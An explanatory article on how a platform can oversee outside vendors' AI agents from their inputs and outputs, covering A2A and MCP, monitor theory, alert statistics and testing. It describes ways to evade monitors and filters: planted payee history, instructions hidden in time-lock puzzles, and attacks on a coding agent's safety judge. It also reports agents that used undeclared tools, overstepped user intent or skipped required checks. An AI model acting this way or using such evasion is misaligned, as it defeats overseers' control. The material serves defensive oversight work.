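# Overseeing third-party AI agents through their inputs and outputs alone

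## What does a platform see of another vendor's agent?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. Companies use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and increasingly hand work to agents that other companies build and run. The company that hands over the work usually sees only the request it sent and the reply it received. The steps in between run on someone else's computers, under instructions someone else wrote, and often on a model that a third company owns. Overseeing third-party agents means trying to establish, from the request and reply alone, whether the work was what the vendor promised.

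The practice has a commercial cause. Companies build agents on different models and tools, and common standards now let them connect those agents without building each connection by hand, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains. As these connections multiply, each company has less control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings by how much common governance the agents share. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can inspect and change any of them. Where several organisations work under agreed rules, each can do this only with its own agents. On the open internet, there may be no agreed rules. A company that has hired an outside vendor under contract is closest to the middle setting, because it can make demands of the vendor but cannot inspect the vendor's agent at will.

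### Agents, models and the companies behind them

Reid and colleagues define an agent as a system that repeatedly plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has and observes the outcome. The planning comes from the model, a trained network that takes text (and often images) as input and produces text as output. To look up an order or make a payment, the model needs a harness, the software around it that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. If the model outputs a request for the details of an order, the harness queries the database and puts the answer into the model's next input. Reid and colleagues call the additional software that provides tools and memory the scaffold, but "harness" can stand for both here because nobody can tell them apart from outside.

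An agent's behaviour depends on all of these parts. The same model may decide the same case differently if it has different instructions or access to a different database, so an outsider who knew only the model's name would know only part of what matters.

The vendor is the company that builds or operates the outside agent, though it may rent the model from another company. The orchestrating platform, or platform, assigns tasks to agents, passes messages between them and acts on their results. The interface is the boundary between platform and vendor, where the platform sends inputs and receives outputs, including any calls the agent makes to the platform's own tools. An agent is a black box to the platform if the platform cannot inspect its weights (the numbers in the model set by training), instructions, internal steps or logs.

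### Ten thousand refund claims a month

Take a retailer whose platform passes 10,000 refund claims a month to an outside vendor's agent. The agent may grant refunds of up to $200, so a month in which it granted every claim at the limit would cost the retailer $2 million. The retailer sets five rules:

1. No refund exceeds $200.
2. No order receives more than one refund.
3. Every claim gets an answer within 24 hours.
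4. The vendor uses customer data to decide the claim and for nothing else.
5. The decision does not depend on the customer's ethnicity.

### One claim, there and back

Suppose a customer asks for a $140 refund on a coat that arrived with a torn lining, and attaches a photograph. The platform contacts the vendor's agent through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for handing tasks from one company's agent to another's. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) divides such an exchange into five steps: finding the agent's published description, reading it, sending a message, following the task and collecting the result.

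The platform sees its own side of all five. It fetches the description and learns from it where to send claims and how to log in. It sends a message with the customer's complaint, the order number and the photograph. The vendor's server returns a task number and a status, first "submitted" and then "working".

Once the vendor receives the claim, the platform cannot see what happens to it. The vendor's harness assembles an input for the model from the vendor's standing instructions, the claim and perhaps some notes on the customer's earlier claims. The instructions might tell the model to refuse doubtful cases, or to approve anything under $50 because reviewing it costs more, but neither the platform nor the retailer can read them. The harness then calls the model, perhaps once, perhaps thirty times. The model may run on the vendor's machines or on those of a model company, which then also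 receives the customer's photograph. The vendor may also pass the photograph to a second agent, run by a firm the retailer has never heard of, and the vendor's systems may keep a copy of the claim for a day or permanently.

The platform sees some of the exchange if the agent needs more information, such as a receipt. A2A's "input required" status pauses the task until the platform supplies it. At the end, the status changes to "completed" and the platform receives the result: refund of $140 granted, lining torn. If the agent paid the customer through the vendor's own access to a payment processor, the platform didn't see the payment either. It has only the agent's report of the payment until it checks the payment ledger, which is the system of record (the authoritative store) for refunds.

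This opacity is intentional. The A2A specification lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents cooperate using declared capabilities and exchanged information, and need not share their plans or how their tools work. That suits vendors, who have trade secrets and other customers' data to protect, but it limits what the platform can do while a task is running. The platform can ask the vendor's server to cancel a task, but the specification does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. It can also request the task's history, but the server may return fewer messages than requested, and the history consists of messages, not model calls.

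The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes two gaps that engineers at the data company Eon found when they connected their company's assistant to separately run agents. A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it. The engineers wrote an extension for the origin of answers and put the asker's identity into an existing field, which worked because Eon controlled both ends. A retailer and its vendor would have to negotiate such an arrangement. The engineers would still choose A2A again.

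*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes this loss more generally. It divides a full record of an automated decision into six parts: the decision's context, its logic, the system boundaries it crossed, indicators of its quality, any human override, and its timing. Software that applies fixed rules provides five of the six by construction, while a system of agents that delegate to one another provides none of them completely, because the evidence is scattered among the companies involved. These conclusions come from analyzing designs, not from measuring running systems. For a refund claim, the platform does hold some of the record, such as when the claim went out, when the answer came back and the amount, but it has none of the decision's logic.

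### Three arrangements

How much the platform sees depends on where the parts of the agent run. In the torn coat case, the platform had message-only access, meaning the vendor runs the whole agent and the platform sees only the tasks it sends and the answers it gets back.

Under action-visible access, the vendor still runs the model or the agent on its own machines, but the agent's tool calls run on the platform's systems, which record them. To refund the $140, the agent has to call the retailer's refund tool, so the platform sees the call before any money moves.

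A platform can see more than messages if it hosts the agent itself. In this arrangement, the vendor delivers its agent software, which runs in an environment the platform controls. Cloud companies already sell suitable hosting. For example, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service can host and operate agents that communicate over A2A, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Oversight depends on who administers the environment. If the vendor rents the cloud account, the platform again sees only the messages it exchanges with the agent.

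| Part of the refund claim | Message-only access | Action-visible access | Platform-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, follow-up questions, final answer | Seen | Seen | Seen |
| Order lookup and refund payment | Only as the agent reports them, or later in the retailer's records | Seen call by call, if they use the platform's tools | Seen call by call, if they use the platform's tools |
| Vendor's instructions to the model | Hidden | Hidden, unless the platform runs the harness | Partly open, depending on how the vendor packages the software |
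| Model calls | Hidden | Hidden, unless the platform runs the harness | Seen as outgoing traffic if the model runs elsewhere; the model behind the address stays hidden |
| Subcontracted agents | Hidden | Hidden | Connections to them seen, their work hidden |
| Stored customer data | Hidden | Hidden | Seen inside the environment, not once a copy has left it |

The information in the middle columns can change a verdict on an agent. *Auditing behavioral compliance* (Red Hat, 2026) describes a weather agent that receives an off-topic request and politely replies that it can only help with the weather. The text of the reply is appropriate, but the record of tool calls shows that the agent had first used tools its description never mentioned. Red Hat says its auditing software can detect this pattern but doesn't report how often it occurs. The detection also relies on records from inside the agent's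 runtime. A retailer with action-visible access would see such a call only if it went to one of the retailer's own tools, and not, for example, to a database on the vendor's side.

### What the two protocols carry

A2A is a protocol that agents use to pass work to each other. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects: the agent's description, the task with its status, the messages, and the artifacts (the results). Google published it in April 2025. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, and by November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, with 1.1 a release candidate, as Rijo reports. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees the other protocol relevant here.

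The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. An MCP server can offer an agent tools to call, resources to read and ready-made prompts, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). One agent may well use both protocols, accepting the refund claim over A2A and then looking up the order over MCP. If the retailer owns the MCP server, the access is action-visible for that step.

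The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. Its announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a sample call that contains a tool's name, its arguments, and the name and version of the calling software. For the torn coat, the call would name the refund tool and give the order number and the amount, $140. The tool's name is also in the web request's header, so a gateway in front of the retailer's systems can admit or refuse calls by tool without reading the body. The amount is in the body, so a gateway that limits refunds to $200 must read that too.

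In the new version, calls no longer belong to a session, so a platform that wants a trace, meaning the time-ordered record of the events it observes in one task, needs its own way to link them, such as a claim number that the agent has to pass back each time. The caller's name is also self-reported, and Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends in its list of changes that callers identify themselves but does not require it. A call shows what the agent requested, but not why or which model made the request.

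### What a vendor declares about its agent

A vendor that uses A2A publishes an Agent Card, a short machine-readable file, usually at a fixed web address. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's fields. The vendor must give the agent's name, a description, a version number, the addresses where it takes tasks, the formats it accepts and returns, its technical capabilities and its skills. The name of the company behind the agent and a cryptographic signature are optional. A signature helps show who issued the card, but not whether its contents are true.

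The card has no field for the underlying model. The version number is the agent's, and the vendor decides when to change it, so a vendor could replace the model without changing the card. A vendor could use the free-text description or a protocol extension to name its model, or to say that the agent never refunds more than $200, but both would be the vendor's own claims.

Red Hat observes that the card's designers intended its declarations for discovery and routing, which means finding an agent and deciding which tasks to send it, not for enforcement. Eon's assistant uses cards this way. It turns each card into a menu entry and decides when to pick an agent based on the agent's description of itself. Ghumare therefore advises vendors to treat the example requests on a card more like product copy than documentation. In agent marketplaces, attackers have already exploited trust in these descriptions.

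Even the form of the cards is unreliable. In *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, the directory APIs.io counted 421 providers that serve an Agent Card and found that 258 of the cards, about 61%, conform to the 1.0.0 specification. A conforming card has the right fields in the right places, but that is no evidence that the agent does what the fields describe.

### Six claims to verify

A vendor that takes on the refund work makes six claims, some in writing and some implied by the answer and invoice it sends. The retailer has a reason to check each one.

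1. Who operates the agent. The retailer signed a contract with one company, and an impostor or an undisclosed subcontractor may be answering in its place.
2. Which model and version it runs. A vendor may win the contract with an expensive model and then serve a cheaper one, a practice known as model substitution.
3. That the agent keeps to the rules, which here means the five that the retailer has set.
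4. That it did what it reports. "Photograph examined, $140 refunded" contains two reports. The ledger can confirm the refund, but no record on the retailer's side shows that anything examined the photograph.
5. How it treats data. The vendor or its model supplier could keep the photographs, or train a new model on them, without any change in the answers.
6. What it bills for. At a fixed price per claim the retailer can count to 10,000 by itself. If the vendor charges for model usage, the quantity on the invoice comes from a meter that only the vendor can read.

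Proving one claim does little to prove the others. A platform can confirm which company runs an agent, but that company may be using a different model than it claims, and even the correct model can refund the same order twice. A vendor that keeps every refund under $200 and answers within the hour can still sell customers' addresses.

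## Which rules can be enforced by watching the interface?

A platform that cannot look inside a vendor's agent can still place a monitor at the interface. The monitor is a program that reads each event as it arrives and either allows or blocks it. Firewalls and operating systems have worked this way for decades. Computer scientists proved which rules such a monitor can enforce long before anyone built AI agents on language models. Their results apply to these agents because the proofs don't depend on what happens inside the monitored program.

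### What a monitor can do if it can only halt

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that follow a program step by step and can intervene only by terminating it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor observes only one execution, so the rule must classify each execution as allowed or forbidden without reference to others. The monitor also has no information about later steps. If the steps so far break the rule, it must stop the program even if a later step might have put things right, because the program may never take that step. It must also reject a forbidden execution after a finite number of steps, since otherwise it would never act.

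Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. Formally, a set P of allowed executions is a safety property if for every execution σ outside P there is a number i such that σ[..i]τ is also outside P for every continuation τ, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. Every violation therefore happens at a definite point in a single trace, and nothing later can repair it. "No refund exceeds $200" is a safety property because once a $250 refund has gone out, the trace violates the rule however it continues. Schneider proved that no halting monitor can enforce a rule that is not a safety property.

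Some sensible rules can't be enforced by watching the interface, because a monitor can never detect a violation. For example, "every claim eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, which means that any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. However long a customer has waited, the answer could still arrive tomorrow.

Rules about information flow can't be enforced this way either, but for a different reason. Schneider explains that whether information flows from x to y in a given execution depends partly on the values y takes in other possible executions. Suppose the agent refuses a claim from a customer in a poor district. The address affected the decision only if the agent would have paid the same claim from a rich district. The trace of the refusal is the same whether or not it would have, so the trace can't show whether the address mattered.

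When a monitor cannot enforce the intended rule, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one. Any safety property that implies the intended rule will work, but it will also forbid some harmless executions. For example, if the platform strips the address from every claim, the agent cannot take the address from the claim, but it also cannot use the address to check a complaint about a late delivery.

### Monitors that hold events back

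Halting is a crude response. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker also let the monitor insert steps of its own and suppress a step while the program carries on.

Suppose the retailer requires a written reason for every refund, and the agent sends the refund call a second before the reason. A halting monitor has to refuse the call because the refund has no reason yet. A monitor that can suppress and insert accepts the call, holds the payment and releases it when the reason arrives. The payment system never receives an unexplained refund, and an honest agent's work isn't disrupted. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

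Ligatti and colleagues proved that these monitors can enforce rules they call infinite renewal properties, provided that a computer can decide the rule on finite traces and that doing nothing complies with it. Under such a rule, an endless execution is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a valid state. These rules include every safety property and some liveness properties, but not "every claim eventually gets an answer". With 10,000 claims a month, some claim is nearly always open, so there may never be a moment in the trace when the agent has answered them all, even if it answers each one within the hour. Ligatti and colleagues analyze the same case for a program that opens and closes resources, and find that a monitor can enforce the rule only if there is a single resource.

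Holding an event back also requires that the agent can continue without the real result. A monitor cannot hold an email until it has seen the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. If the monitor holds a payment until the agent writes a reason for it, and the agent needs the payment's confirmation number before it writes the reason, the agent will wait indefinitely.

### Events the platform can only observe

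Schneider already knew that no monitor can enforce certain safety properties. Basin, Jugé and colleagues explained why in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by distinguishing events a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

A monitor can enforce a rule that refers to any number of events outside its control, as long as it can block the step that breaks the rule. For example, a rule might forbid anyone from logging in for three time units after a failed login. The monitor can't stop the failures or the clock, but it can enforce the rule by refusing logins, because only a login can break it. It can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of every request. This rule is also a safety property, since the fourth tick without a delivery breaks it for good, but the monitor can't block the tick and can only record the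 breach.

When the vendor hosts the agent, the platform can block only a few events. It cannot terminate the agent, as Schneider's monitors would, but it can stop sending claims, refuse calls to its own tools and discard answers. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, which presents the monitoring framework AgenticRV, Ferrando (2026) sorts the events of both agent protocols, A2A and MCP, by whether a monitor can block them. In A2A, a monitor on the platform's side can hold outgoing messages, task requests and cancellation requests. Status updates, results and failures are observations, and receiving them gives no control over the remote agent. In MCP, a monitor can hold a tool call before it reaches the tool, but only if the platform has placed the monitor in the call's path instead of just sending it copies.

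*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) adds a finer division that fits the refund case well. The platform can block the agent's answer but cannot write one in the vendor's name. It can add a delay before a payment but cannot remove one. It can send or withhold its own messages to customers, but it can only observe a payment that the agent makes through the vendor's processor. It cannot enforce any rules about model calls or copies of the customer's photograph, because it never sees them.

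The retailer can change which rules are enforceable by changing which system issues refunds. The platform can refuse a $250 refund requested through the retailer's own tool, but a refund made through the vendor's processor can only be detected afterwards.

### The five rules, one by one

| Rule | Kind of rule | Agent pays through the vendor's processor | Agent must call the retailer's refund tool |
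|---|---|---|---|
| No refund over $200 | Safety property that a single event can break | Detect in the ledger | Prevent |
| One refund per order | Safety property that requires memory | Detect in the ledger | Prevent |
| Answer within 24 hours | Safety property broken by the clock | Detect, or answer in the agent's place | Detect, or answer in the agent's place |
| Customer data only for the claim | Information flow | Neither | Neither |
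| No dependence on ethnicity | Comparison between executions | Neither | Neither |

The $200 limit takes one comparison per call, provided the monitor reads the currency as well as the number.

"One refund per order" is harder to enforce because a second refund looks exactly like a legitimate first one. The monitor has to keep a record of past refunds. It can do this as one of Schneider's security automata, which consist of a stored state and a rule for updating it at each event. Here the state is a set R of orders that have had a refund.

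1. At the start, R is empty.
2. When a refund request for order o arrives, the monitor checks whether R contains o.
3. If it does, the monitor blocks the request. Otherwise it adds o to R and releases the payment.

After a month R holds at most 10,000 order numbers, so storage isn't a problem. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one trace. Two claims about the same coat are separate A2A tasks, and a monitor that starts afresh with each task would allow both refunds. The monitor has to read the refund requests from all tasks as one trace and group them by order number. Ferrando tested a monitor with such identifiers removed. The rule let an agent send a report about an incident only after approval for that incident. Without the identifiers, the monitor accepted the approval for incident A as permission to report on incident B.

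Ferrando also states conditions under which a monitor prevents violations, and each applies to the refund case. Every effect has to pass through the monitor, so if the retailer's staff can also grant refunds by phone, R has to include those from the payment ledger. Checks and payments have to happen in sequence, or the monitor will approve two simultaneous requests for one order because the order isn't in R yet. If the monitor crashes, payments have to stop rather than go through unchecked. There is also a problem if the bank rejects the transfer after the monitor has added the order to R, because the customer can then never get the money. A third state solves this. The monitor marks the order as "pending" when it releases the payment, then as refunded or free again once the ledger shows the outcome.

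Replacing "eventually" with "within 24 hours" gives the monitor an exact moment at which to act. Schneider notes that a maximum waiting time turns availability into a safety property. By the argument of Basin and colleagues, however, the platform still cannot force the vendor to answer in time. If the rule lets anyone answer the customer, the platform can meet the deadline itself, for example by withdrawing the claim from the agent at hour 20 and passing it to an employee. The employee would then also get some claims that the agent would have answered in time, say at hour 22.

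The rule on customer data can't be enforced by watching the interface, for two reasons. First, almost everything relevant happens on the vendor's machines, outside the trace. Second, even a complete record of those machines would not show whether the vendor used the data "for nothing else", because that depends on whether its other business would have run differently without the data. Stricter rules about what the platform sends and where the data may travel can be enforced instead, and these belong with sandboxes.

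An agent's decision depends on ethnicity if the agent would have decided the same claim differently for a customer of a different ethnicity. Each trace contains only one customer, so the platform can check for this better by testing the agent than by monitoring it. It can send the agent matched claims that differ only in the customer's name and compare the decisions.

The platform can monitor a related rule if it treats the whole month as one trace. "Refusal rates for two groups never differ by more than five percentage points over the last 1,000 claims" is then a safety property. Richer temporal logics can express it, but the simplest cannot because, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out, they cannot compute rates over a moving window. To check the rule, the retailer would need to know its customers' ethnicity. Even then, equal rates would not prove that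 the agent ignores ethnicity, since it could refuse one group's claims more often for coats and less often for shoes.

### From schema checks to temporal logic

The simplest monitors in use are schema checks, which test whether a message has the required fields, with the right types and permitted values. A schema with a maximum of 200 in the amount field enforces the first refund rule. A schema check has no memory, so it cannot enforce the second rule.

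*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what schema checks miss. An agent processing dashcam footage estimates how the camera moved, then uses the estimate to mark moving objects for a self-driving car. The rules require the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent skips this step. Each call is well formed and the final output passes its format check, so the car's planning system receives an unverified result.

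Their monitor, VIGIL, catches this by turning each tool call into a typed event and filling in the general rule with values from the current run. It then passes both to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. If the next call would violate the rule, VIGIL blocks it. On 152 labelled runs, it detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. VIGIL monitors only tool calls, so it misses computations inside an opaque script. Li and colleagues record the calls in a sandbox around the agent, which gives a fuller trace than a retailer gets at the interface.

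Other monitors use rules written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at some earlier point". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded agent runs from public benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor for such rules. It starts with five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as moving money or deleting files. In recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in what the agent reads, these rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%.

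The problem lay in the AgentDojo recordings, not the logic. They contain no approvals, so the rule "no transfer without approval" flagged every transfer. A more specific rule, which flags only transfers to payees not in the account's history, did better. Compared with a rule that flags every unapproved payment, it reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. With only 25 harmless banking runs for that model, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but false alarms also fell across 700 such runs pooled from many models.

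An attacker can evade rules that rely on history by writing into that history. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that made the attacker's account look like a known payee, 94% of the flagged banking runs no longer raised an alarm. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if it came back from a lookup the agent had actually made, which reduced the evasion to zero without losing any detections. An attacker who controls the tool behind the lookup could still evade this rule. The equivalent rule for refunds takes the customer's card number from the order record and never from the agent's message.

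Kekatos and colleagues also propose recording twelve fields for every event, including a timestamp, the object and recipient of the action, an approval number, a session number and the state before and after. The retailer can record most of these for its own refund tool, though it has to supply the session number itself.

Several 2026 designs do more than block calls, though not all of them suit an outsider. *MENTOR* (2026) combines temporal rules with constraints on a call's arguments. When it blocks a call, it can tell the agent which step has to come first or which values would be acceptable, and a platform could return this advice as the refund tool's reply. MENTOR can also suppress forbidden calls while the model is generating them, but this requires access to the model. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies a system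 called CaMeLoT as the closest comparison to its own approach. CaMeLoT checks an agent's whole plan before execution, which an outsider can't do if the vendor's agent doesn't reveal its plan.

### When the events are in plain language

Some rules concern what the agent tells the customer. The rule "Never refuse a claim before asking for the missing receipt" gives a clear order of events, but a program has to recognise from free text that the agent has asked for the receipt. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model to label each message with the events it contains, and temporal logic to track their order.

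After every message, TRAC rewrites the rule into whatever remains to be satisfied. The verdict is "violated" if no later messages could satisfy what remains, and "satisfied" if none could break it. Otherwise the verdict stays open, which is the only correct verdict for an unanswered claim under a rule that sets no deadline. The "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are provably right as long as every label is right.

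Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with asking a language model to read the whole log and find the violations. Small models that only labelled events, combined with the temporal logic, outperformed much larger models acting as judges. The comparison favours TRAC somewhat, because the reference verdicts came from the same temporal method with perfect labels. A separate experiment gives independent evidence against relying on the judges. When asked whether event B followed event A in an artificial log, smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart. Frontier models handled that question well but declined in a similar way on more complex rules and when they had to check up to 20 rules at once. A monitor that uses ordinary code to count events and store earlier ones has neither problem.

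Some questions can't be reduced to a formula, such as whether the photograph supports a $140 refund. For these, a model-based judge may be the only automatic option. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. A quick first stage reads each risky tool call and answers only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers "block", a second stage reasons through the same material before deciding.

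The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. A refund judge could likewise receive the complaint, the photograph and the refund call, but not the agent's justification for the refund.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But the full system also missed more of the 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, 17% compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

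Anthropic has since strengthened the judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, spent two weeks constructing attacks on the judge, and that the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. The attacks are artificial, so these figures do not predict the miss rate in ordinary use.

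### Nine true alerts in 109

Two numbers describe how well any such check works. Its power is the probability that it detects a violation, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags something harmless. To predict how many of its alerts will be genuine, the retailer also needs to know how common violations are.

Suppose that 10 of the month's 10,000 messages are bad, and that the check catches 90% of bad messages and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

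- Of the 10 bad messages, it flags 10 × 0.90 = 9.
- Of the 9,990 harmless ones, it flags 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100.

The platform gets about 109 alerts, of which 9, or one in twelve, are genuine. Catching every violation would add only one true alert, while lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 90 false ones. A second stage like Anthropic's can therefore be worth adding even though it misses more violations.

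By the same calculation, alarms would be less reliable for the retailer than on benchmarks. VIGIL's alarms were correct 89.6% of the time on a set of runs with many violations. Its false-alarm rate was below 10%, but a rate near 10% would give the retailer almost 1,000 false alerts a month and only nine or ten real ones. The five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues, which raised false alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs, would give more than 2,900 false alerts. An exact rule, such as a comparison with $200, raises no false alarms if the amounts are right, however rare violations are.

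Whether one genuine alert in twelve is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. If the platform automatically refuses every flagged refund, it turns away about 100 honest customers a month to stop 9 bad payments. If an employee spends five minutes on each alert, the 109 alerts take about nine hours, compared with more than 800 hours for reading all 10,000 messages. Blocked calls in Anthropic's coding agent take even less human time, because each one goes back to the agent with a reason and the agent usually finds another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

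Employees who review mostly false alerts also stop looking closely. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous in each session. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automatic judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The gap between the testers and the judge may be smaller elsewhere, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the artificial environment and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, a retailer cannot assume that all 9 genuine alerts will lead to a refusal.

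### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Content filters are monitors that judge what a message means. A platform can filter claims before they reach the agent and answers before they reach the customer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that neither kind of filter can work against every model.

Their main theorem concerns filters on the input. For any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, there are a model and a source of adversarial prompts, about as fast as the innocent source, that can induce the model to produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

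The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are encrypted messages that anyone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open, even for someone with many computers. The best-known candidate relies on repeatedly squaring a number modulo a product of two large primes, which nobody knows how to speed up by working in parallel. In the construction, an attacker puts a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle, then uses the puzzle in place of the random numbers that an innocent source would use to choose its words. The resulting text reads like any other prompt. The model recovers the puzzle from the text, opens it and follows the instruction, but a filter that runs for less time than the model stops before it can open the puzzle.

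If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the attack defeats even filters that run much longer, for any polynomial amount of time. This version assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. That is a weaker assumption than the existence of time-lock puzzles. This version corresponds to a dishonest vendor employee telling friends how to phrase their complaints.

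A similar theorem applies to output filters, again assuming time-lock puzzles exist. For every model there is a second one, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can tell these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The standard of harm must be one the filter cannot compute, because, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes, a computable test for harm would itself be a filter.

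Ball and colleagues prove that external filters cannot guarantee safety by constructing models for the purpose. They concede that these models may behave in contrived ways, but warn that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. The proofs do not imply that a filter fails against the clumsy fraud and ordinary mistakes that make up most bad claims. In tests on existing models, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that filters with more computation let less harmful output through but never reduced it to zero, although they identified harm only by keywords.

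Ball and colleagues also point out that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A simple filter can check whether a refund exceeds $200 or whether the order has already been refunded, and a hidden instruction in the complaint does not change the result. A customer colluding with someone at the vendor might still get a $140 refund for an undamaged coat past every filter, but could not use the retailer's refund tool to get $2,000 for it or to get the $140 twice.

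## How much can testing prove about an agent?

Testing lets the platform choose which claims the agent handles, whereas a monitor can judge only those that customers send. The platform can invent a customer, an order and a complaint, decide the correct outcome in advance, send the claim through the usual interface and compare the agent's answer with its own. This works even with message-only access, and it can check compliance with rules that no monitor can enforce, such as the ban on decisions that depend on ethnicity. How much a clean result proves depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

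### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose the agent decides an unknown share p of claims wrongly, and the platform draws n test claims at random from the kinds of claims it receives. If the tests are independent, the agent passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with passing every test, at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p ≈ 3/n for large n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

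| Clean tests | Failure rate still possible | Wrong decisions in a month of 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 claims would affect the retailer about once a month. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the platform would need to run about 30,000 random tests, which is as many claims as customers send in three months. With 10,000 tests, the platform would still have a 37% chance of missing it.

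Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that observing no adverse events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. The same question applies to refunds. If the person or program checking the agent's answers catches only half of the wrong ones, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Even if the checker catches every wrong answer, one failure in the n tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

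Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that only 299 clean tests are needed to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Clean tests provide much less evidence about rare failures. For example, 520 clean tests multiply the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by almost 14, but multiply the odds that it is 0.005% rather than 0.01% by less than 1.03.

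A test that clearly distinguishes good models from bad ones can replace thousands of ordinary tests. In Kaur's illustration, a bad model fails a test 90% of the time and a good model 10% of the time. One pass is then as informative as about 4,400 passes on a test that the bad model fails 0.1% of the time and the good model 0.05% of the time. If the retailer suspects that the agent ignores photographs, it should attach pictures of the wrong product to a few claims. The result would settle the suspicion quickly but would not show how often the agent errs on ordinary claims. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) scores fourteen ways of choosing tests separately on how well they estimate an agent's success rate and how early they find failures.

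Many test sets are too small to support a verdict of pass or fail. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, therefore allows a third verdict, "inconclusive". In its example, an agent has to pass at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the lower end of the confidence interval for its pass rate is 78.9%, so the tester can't yet confirm that the agent meets the standard.

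### Tests that can stop at any time

The rule of three assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. In practice, testers look at the results as they come in, pursue whatever seems suspicious and stop when they feel sure. This is a serious error with conventional statistics. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who recalculates a significance test after every claim will eventually reject even an agent that meets the standard.

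One remedy treats testing as a series of bets. Suppose the vendor promises that the agent decides at least 95% of claims correctly in every product category of any size. The tester starts with $1 of imaginary money and bets that the agent's true accuracy in some category is 80%.

1. After each correct decision, the tester multiplies the money by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.
2. After each wrong decision, the tester multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, or 4.
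3. If the money reaches $20, the tester rejects the vendor's promise.

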